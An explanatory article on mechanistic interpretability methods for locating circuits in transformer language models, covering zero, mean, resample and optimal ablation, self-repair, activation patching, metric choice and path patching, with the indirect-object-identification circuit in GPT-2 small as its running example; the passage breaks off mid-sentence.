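# Locating circuits in neural networks: ablation, activation patching and the alternatives

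## What a circuit is and what it means to locate one

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's parts that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Nothing in the finished network marks which parts serve which behaviour. To locate a circuit, researchers change something in the network, measure how its outputs change, and infer which parts matter. Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

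### From text to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's *logit*, a score for how likely the token is to come next. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

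where $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside language models, has an example with GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use constantly because it is small and well studied. The prompt mentions John and Mary and breaks off just before it names the person to whom John gave some milk. The token for "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of about 70%.

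The 18.09 means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any of the probabilities. The difference between two logits is more informative, because $z_a - z_b$ equals the natural log of $p(a)/p(b)$. Many experiments therefore score the network by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If the right answer, "Mary", has a logit of 18 and "John" has a logit of 15, the logit difference is 3, and "Mary" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "John". A logit difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative one means the wrong name is more probable.

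A logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, and ordinary text has no specified wrong answer. The usual measure for such text is the *per-token loss*, minus the natural log of the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0.36 if that probability is 70% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

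### Components and the residual stream

Between the tokens and the logits, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these vectors as a shared communication channel, the *residual stream*. Each vector starts as a representation of the token at its position. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. What a layer adds stays in the vectors unless a later layer adds its negative.

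A layer has two stages. In the first, several *attention heads* work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns attention weights to that position and the ones before it. It uses these weights to average vectors computed from those positions, then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large attention weight. The second stage is the *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the vector again before adding the result to the stream. Barez and colleagues' survey associates MLP layers with transforming information and retrieving facts.

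Ignoring some rescaling steps, the final vector at a position is a plain sum,

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l$$

with $h_0$ the initial token vector, $a_i$ the output of head $i$ and $m_l$ the output of MLP layer $l$. The logits come from multiplying this sum by one last matrix.

The numbers in all these matrices are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular text to its logits. They include the attention weights, which, despite their name, are computed anew for each text. A *component* is any part that an experimenter treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a chosen subset of the weights.

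### The circuit as a subgraph

Every component takes its input from the running sum, so each one can affect all the components after it. The network is a directed graph, with components as nodes and possible flows of information as edges. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, plus 12 MLP layers, which makes 156 nodes and more than eleven thousand possible connections. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, made up of a subset of the components and the connections between them. There are roughly $10^{47}$ subsets of 156 components, which is too many to test one by one.

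Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after an injury there. In the 2010s, researchers applied the same reasoning to image networks, switching off single units and recording which kinds of picture the network then got wrong. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "circuit" to the field in *Zoom In*, an essay that took neuroscience and cell biology as its models and proposed tracing a network neuron by neuron. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the large positive weights lie along a curve, so one can see from the weights how the network assembles a curve from shorter pieces.

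The nodes in *Zoom In* were features, meaning directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable. Work on language models has often used whole heads and MLP layers instead, which are coarser. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets the user choose how fine the components are, within what the architecture allows. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the aim as finding a minimal set of components *necessary* for a behaviour, while Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, look for a sparse subgraph *sufficient* to reproduce it. These criteria give different results when a network has redundant components. If two heads do the same job and either could do it alone, neither is necessary, and a search for necessary components misses both. *Circuit Stability Characterizes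 Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a "soft circuit", which gives every edge a real number instead of marking it as in or out.

### Two standing examples

The most studied circuit in a language model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and found a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the repeated one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with about half of the probability going to other tokens. That probably explains why *Reading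 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, since a third word can outrank both names. The logit difference doesn't detect such failures because it compares only the two names, which is useful for isolating the choice between them but a limitation for other purposes.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads by working backwards from the logits and swapping activations between prompts. Three groups of heads are mainly responsible for the model's answer. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name has occurred before. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* pick up this signal and pass it on (S stands for the subject, John). This causes the *name mover heads* to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and raise the logit of "Mary". The circuit also contains heads that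 lower the logit of the right name. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads but 1.1% of its head-position pairs, because each head matters only at particular positions in the sentence.

The other example is simpler and appears in many models. Suppose a story mentions "Osric Vandermeer", two words that rarely appeared together in the network's training data, and "Osric" appears again some paragraphs later. A good guess for the next word is "Vandermeer". (For simplicity, each name is treated as one token.) The *induction circuit* makes this guess with two heads in different layers, as Elhage and colleagues worked out in small transformers without MLP layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "Vandermeer" now contains the information that "Osric" came before it. When "Osric" recurs, the later head, called the induction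 head, attends to that position and raises the logit of the token there. The later head uses the earlier head's output, so the circuit needs at least two attention layers.

The rule works whatever the two tokens are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit. This task has no obvious wrong answer whose logit could be subtracted, so per-token loss is the natural measure. The loss is high on the first "Vandermeer" and low on the second, where damage to the induction circuit should raise it.

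### Where and what

Locating a circuit is different from explaining it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "where", the part of the network that performs the computation, and a "what", the algorithm that part carries out. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for where the network might implement it.

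For the IOI circuit, the "where" is the list of 26 heads and their connections, and the "what" is a three-step procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The evidence for each is different. Wang and colleagues located the name mover heads by the drop in logit difference when they interfered with these heads. They needed another experiment to show that the heads *copy* names. They took the vector at the position of a name, passed it through the matrices a head applies to whatever it attends to, and converted the result into logits. For the name mover heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

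Researchers can locate a component correctly and still explain it wrongly. The induction heads in the IOI circuit help to signal that "John" is a duplicate, but someone who knew such heads only from repeated sequences would guess that they copy the next word.

A circuit's location also depends on how it was sought. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that an explanation is relative to a behaviour and a set of examples, and defines a circuit as sufficient "under specified interventions", so the claim includes how the rest of the network is disabled. The result also depends on which components are considered. Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit only among attention heads, yet the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first. Their circuit of 26 heads therefore identifies which heads matter, given working MLP layers.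 Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so they test their method on artificial networks whose circuits are known in advance.

### What an experimenter can change

Because the final vector is a sum, one can calculate exactly what each component added directly to the output on a single prompt, without running an experiment. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the logit of an answer this way for a task in which the model picks up labels from examples in its prompt. It finds that attention in the last layers contributed nearly five times as much to the logit as attention in the middle layers, while the late MLP layers slightly lowered it. But this calculation leaves out the effects a component has through other components. The duplicate token heads of the IOI circuit work by changing where other heads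 attend, so their direct contributions would show little of their effect, and finding components like these requires an intervention.

An intervention on *activations* affects only a single run. While the network processes a text, the experimenter replaces the output of one component and lets the rest of the computation continue. Researchers do this with hooks, small pieces of code that execute when a given component has finished. Hooks work much the same way in very different models. The software library CircuitKIT (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*) uses them to search for circuits in more than two hundred architectures, but it needs a separate description of each model family before it can edit the weights.

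A change to the *weights* affects every run until someone undoes it. It can have the same effect as replacing activations. For example, setting a head's output matrix to zero is equivalent to replacing its output with zero on every text. But unlike a weight edit, a replacement activation can depend on the prompt, for instance by coming from a different sentence. Weight edits allow very small changes in many directions at once, including directions that span multiple heads and layers.

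An experimenter can also change the *training data*, and so what the network learns, either by training a new network on altered text or by estimating how the existing one would have differed if some pattern had been slightly more common. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) took the first approach, using a training procedure that removed the incentive to copy from the context. Heads with the attention pattern of induction heads were weaker but did not disappear, perhaps because the random initial weights already contain part of the tendency toward that pattern.

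## Ablation: removing a component and measuring the damage

If an attention head matters to a behaviour, the behaviour should suffer when the head stops working. Ablation checks this for one component at a time. To find out which heads of GPT-2 small matter for the IOI sentences, an experimenter would:

1. collect a few hundred such sentences and choose a metric, here the mean logit difference between the two names;
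2. run the network on the sentences and record the metric;
3. pick one head, replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current sentence, and run the network again, so that all later components compute from the altered residual stream;
4. record how far the metric has moved, restore the head, and go on to the next one.

The change in step 4 is the head's *total effect*. It combines the *direct effect*, which is what the head itself adds to the answer's logit, with the effects that pass through other components.

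Step 3 is the difficult one because a transformer's later layers always receive some vector, even when a component is removed, and the experimenter has to choose that vector.

### What to put in the component's place

The simplest choice is a vector of zeros. *Zero ablation* removes everything the head contributed, including any part that is the same for every input. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head's output always lies near some large vector, replacing it with zeros can give the later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training.

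*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a reference dataset. This keeps whatever is constant in that dataset and removes what varies, so the dataset determines what the ablation removes. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which removed the duplication. They averaged separately for each template to preserve the grammar. A mean can also be a value the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs one of two opposite vectors, depending on the text, their average is close to zero.

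Zero and mean ablation can rank two heads differently. In a made-up network that closes brackets, the metric is the logit of ")" minus the logit of ",", measured on texts with an open bracket. Head A adds 3 to this difference on every text. Head B adds 2 if a bracket is open and nothing otherwise. Half the texts in the reference dataset have an open bracket, and no later component responds to either head. Zero ablation lowers the metric by 3 for head A and 2 for head B, so A ranks higher. Mean ablation replaces A's contribution with its average of 3, which changes nothing, and B's with its average of 1, which lowers the metric by 1, so B ranks higher.

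| | Adds, bracket open | Adds, no bracket open | Mean | Damage under zero ablation | Damage under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Head A ranks first under zero ablation, and head B ranks first under mean ablation. Both results are correct, but only the second helps someone looking for the head that detects an open bracket, because head A favours ")" everywhere. If the reference dataset had contained only texts with an open bracket, mean ablation would have shown no damage for either head. For whole circuits, Seth and colleagues warn that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

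*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. This removes the information about the current text and adds information about the other one. In the bracket example, head B's replacement is 2 half the time and 0 half the time, so the damage on a single text is either 0 or 2, with an average of 1. Because results vary a lot between draws, experimenters average over several.

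The replacement is always a real output of the head, but its combination with the rest of the network's activations may never occur on any text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc. Suppose the natural activations are points in a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

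Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the later layers compute as if the text were a different one, or leaves them with a contradictory mixture that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects what the component was contributing. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

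$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts for the task, $M(x)$ is the network's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Under resample ablation, for instance, the expected damage is the average of $g$ over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the minimum of $g$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

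They compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP layer, the damage under *optimal ablation* was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also deletes all the information about the input, so they attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing causes about two thirds of the damage that mean ablation measures for a typical component. They also ranked the components by the damage from replacing each output with its output on the same sentence with different names, a method that avoids most contradictions but needs hand-built prompts. Optimal ablation came closest to this ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

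Optimal ablation needs an optimisation for each component, and it doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every possible value may convey something to the later layers. As with mean ablation, the constant can also supply anything that all the prompts have in common. If every prompt in the bracket example has an open bracket, the best constant for head B is 2, and ablating the head does no damage.

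### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, ablation can understate a component's importance, because later components may make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they ablated all the name mover heads of the IOI circuit at once. These heads write the correct name to the output, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called *backup name mover heads*, compensated. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

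*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the hand-over on prompts with a lower starting logit difference of 2.57. Removing three name movers reduced it to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Two heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name also contribute to the overall compensation, called *self-repair*. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to them.

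Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that required recalling a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

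For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers downstream. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, almost all of which came from the MLP layers.

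A whole layer is a lot to remove, and recalling facts is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used resample ablation on a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset on which Pythia-1B was trained, and they repeated it on other models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

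where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

One study examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair, in which other components compensate for the loss. The compensation was incomplete on average, but for the same head it could be negligible on one token and larger than the original loss on another, where the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, a fixed multiplier can't correct ablation results.

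Some of the compensation came from a small number of neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

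Partial repair interferes less with locating circuits than complete repair would. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if backups restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these should still stand out, although borderline components may fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The backups themselves are much harder to find. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

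### The off-distribution objection

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had learned to repair themselves, but later doubted this. An ablation can produce activations that no text would produce, so the network was never trained to handle them. The apparent repair may be a side effect of these unusual activations.

They found one clear case. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. A head with a large direct effect usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing its output shortens the vector and reduces the factor to some $S'$. Everything that remains then counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no other component after it,

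$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the vector enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the lost contribution, even though no other component has changed what it computes.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Averaged over heads in many layers, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

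Rescaling does not explain the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their normal values during the ablation, and the backups kept about 80% of their increase. They also ranked above the other heads 98% of the time, instead of 94%. To test whether any disturbance of similar size would bring out the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets did not bring out the backups. When the researchers removed the name movers but fixed the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was sustaining the behaviour.

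The backups also move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it normally signals to the later ones that it is done. This would explain self-repair without a dedicated mechanism. Self-repair doesn't seem to occur in every circuit, since they report from informal observation that induction heads show none.

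Two studies from 2026 look for the source of the compensation in the undamaged network. In one, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written. This happened on nearly all tokens in five of the seven model families they examined. When they reduced how much of a layer's output the next layer received, the opposition weakened almost in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote some of the missing content itself. At least part of the apparent repair in these models is thus a correction that the next layer normally makes, and that stops when there is nothing left to correct. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, however, so this correction cannot account for the IOI backups.

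Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a stronger claim, that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition already present before the ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They expressed any replacement value $v$ for such a neuron as a dose,

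$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 is the normal value, $-1$ is the value from the other statement, and 0 is halfway between, with no information about which statement is true.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of $-4$, which goes far beyond swapping in the activation from the false statement. On the false statement it is a dose of $+4$, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. The dose from resample ablation depends on which sample is drawn.

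Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions, and for 68 of them the contribution changed nearly linearly with the dose. If these components switched on only after damage, their contribution would have stayed flat until the dose passed some threshold. For 52 of the 68, the contribution rose as the main neurons' signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

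This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism, at least for true-or-false verdicts, the only task they studied in the larger models. It is weaker evidence that the compensating components *oppose* the answer in normal operation. A rising line fits equally well with a component that already helps a little and helps more as the main signal weakens, which is how the IOI backups behave in Gong and colleagues' measurements. Ahmad and colleagues also estimate rescaling's share at 4.5% at most, far below the earlier 30%. But they swapped the neuron's activation for an opposing one instead of removing it, and a swap may not shorten the final vector.

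There is still no general test for whether an unnatural state has distorted a result. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use, which can produce the expected output by the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this classification can't be checked in a real network, because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Experimenters can at least keep the deviation small. Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to take the replacement from a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect, which tends to keep the activations closer to normal.

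## Activation patching: swapping activations between two prompts

Replacing a component's activations with those from a closely matched prompt keeps them natural and changes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Ablation, by contrast, removes all the information the component carries about a text. This replacement technique, *activation patching*, needs a *clean prompt*, which triggers the behaviour, and a *corrupted prompt*, altered so that it doesn't. For the IOI task, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, whose right answer is "John". Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

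The experimenter runs the network three times. The first run is on the clean prompt and stores (caches) the activations. The second is on the corrupted prompt and gives the baseline. The third is also on the corrupted prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored clean value and lets everything after it recompute. The usual score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

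$$s = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

LD is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" in all three runs. Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and restoring one head raises it to −1.5. The score is then (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so restoring this head alone closes a quarter of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. Scores can fall outside this range, for instance when a head lowers the logit of the right answer.

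Repeating the third run for every component shows how much patching each one changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position before patching single heads, MLP layers or neurons.

The components that activation patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that detect the language, and may miss those that recall the fact. A component that does the same thing on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model needs it to answer. So if the prompts ask which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching cannot find the components that make the model answer with a country.

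### Restoring and breaking

The procedure above puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *denoising*. The reverse, *noising*, puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two methods often identify different components.

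Suppose component C reads from A and B, and only C affects the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If C computes A AND B, restoring only A in the corrupted run (denoising) gives 1 AND 0, which is still 0, so denoising doesn't identify A. Breaking only A in the clean run (noising) gives 0 AND 1, which changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising does. If C computes A OR B, denoising identifies A because 1 OR 0 is 1, and noising doesn't because 0 OR 1 is still 1. The same results hold for B.

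| | Clean into corrupted (denoising) finds | Corrupted into clean (noising) finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

Real networks contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and the name movers of the IOI circuit and their backups behave roughly like the inputs of an OR gate. Experimenters who don't know which to expect should patch in both directions. Even then, patching one site at a time cannot show which components belong together.

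Successful denoising also identifies only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes, and can leave out everything upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors of both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. The neuron's clean value was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it makes the earlier steps unnecessary.

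### Choosing the corruption and the metric

Early studies corrupted their prompts and scored their patches in different ways, which can change which components appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared these choices systematically, always patching clean activations into corrupted runs. One way to corrupt a prompt is to add Gaussian noise to the vectors of its key tokens, with three times the spread of token vectors overall. Another is to replace those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

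On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Gaussian noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLP layers around layer 16. Token replacement produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high. On arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement sometimes showed the stronger concentration.

The two corruptions also gave different results on the IOI task, where the researchers corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name mover heads, neither of the two duplicate token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Gaussian noise detected no name mover heads, one duplicate token head and two S-inhibition heads.

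Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. After token replacement, they attended just as selectively, but to the other name. Under Gaussian noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads closed only 49% of the gap in logit difference under noise, compared with 104% under token replacement. Noise also made an early head that helps with the task appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer token replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

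The choice of tokens to replace also matters. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. That change alters the identity of the names, which is the information that name movers copy.

A probability metric can miss components that work against the right answer, such as the two *negative name movers* of the IOI circuit. In runs corrupted by token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Detection required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so the metric missed it, although the logit difference detected it. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the original answer's probability to 0.0005, and the probability metric then missed both heads.

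Probability also responds unevenly to changes in logit elsewhere in its range. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%, so the same contribution can look large or negligible depending on the baseline. This affects conclusions about where in a sentence the computation happens. In the factual prompts, MLP layers had 4.33 times as much effect at the last token of the subject as at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference.

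A third metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the predictions for the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_a P_{\text{clean}}(a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(a)}{P(a)}$$

The effect of a patch is how much it reduces this divergence from the clean run. KL divergence measures any change from the clean predictions, so it suits behaviours that have no single wrong answer to compare with. However, it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

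Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference, which isolates the choice between the two names and is roughly additive across components. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model usually favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower that answer's logit and appear to help. They advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done. They also advise using prompt pairs that differ narrowly when exploring, and a wide range of prompts when testing a finished hypothesis. Accuracy is a poor guide during exploration because several heads may each contribute without any one changing the top answer.

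### Path patching

Swapping a head's output measures its total effect and doesn't show which later component makes use of the change. Wang and colleagues isolated single routes with *path patching*, which changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) while holding other routes fixed. It takes four runs:

1. Run the original sentence and store every activation.
2. Run a version with three unrelated names and store its activations too.
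3. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head's output frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every path from sender to receiver that goes through them. The third run still recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" path may pass through those. The receiver can be the final vector or one of the inputs to another head. If it is the final vector, the experiment measures the sender's effect on the logits.

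A head has three such inputs, all computed from the residual stream: a *query* vector for the position that is gathering information, and a *key* and a *value* vector for each position it might gather from. The match between query and key determines the attention weight, and the head uses these weights to average the values. Path patching can therefore show whether a sender influences where another head attends or what that head moves.

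### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next. They averaged over at least 200 pairs of sentences. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

They first patched the path from every head to the logits at the final word, "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Altering heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and altering 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. On normal sentences, the first three heads, called name movers, gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). The other two, called negative name movers, write in the direction opposite to the name they attend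 to.

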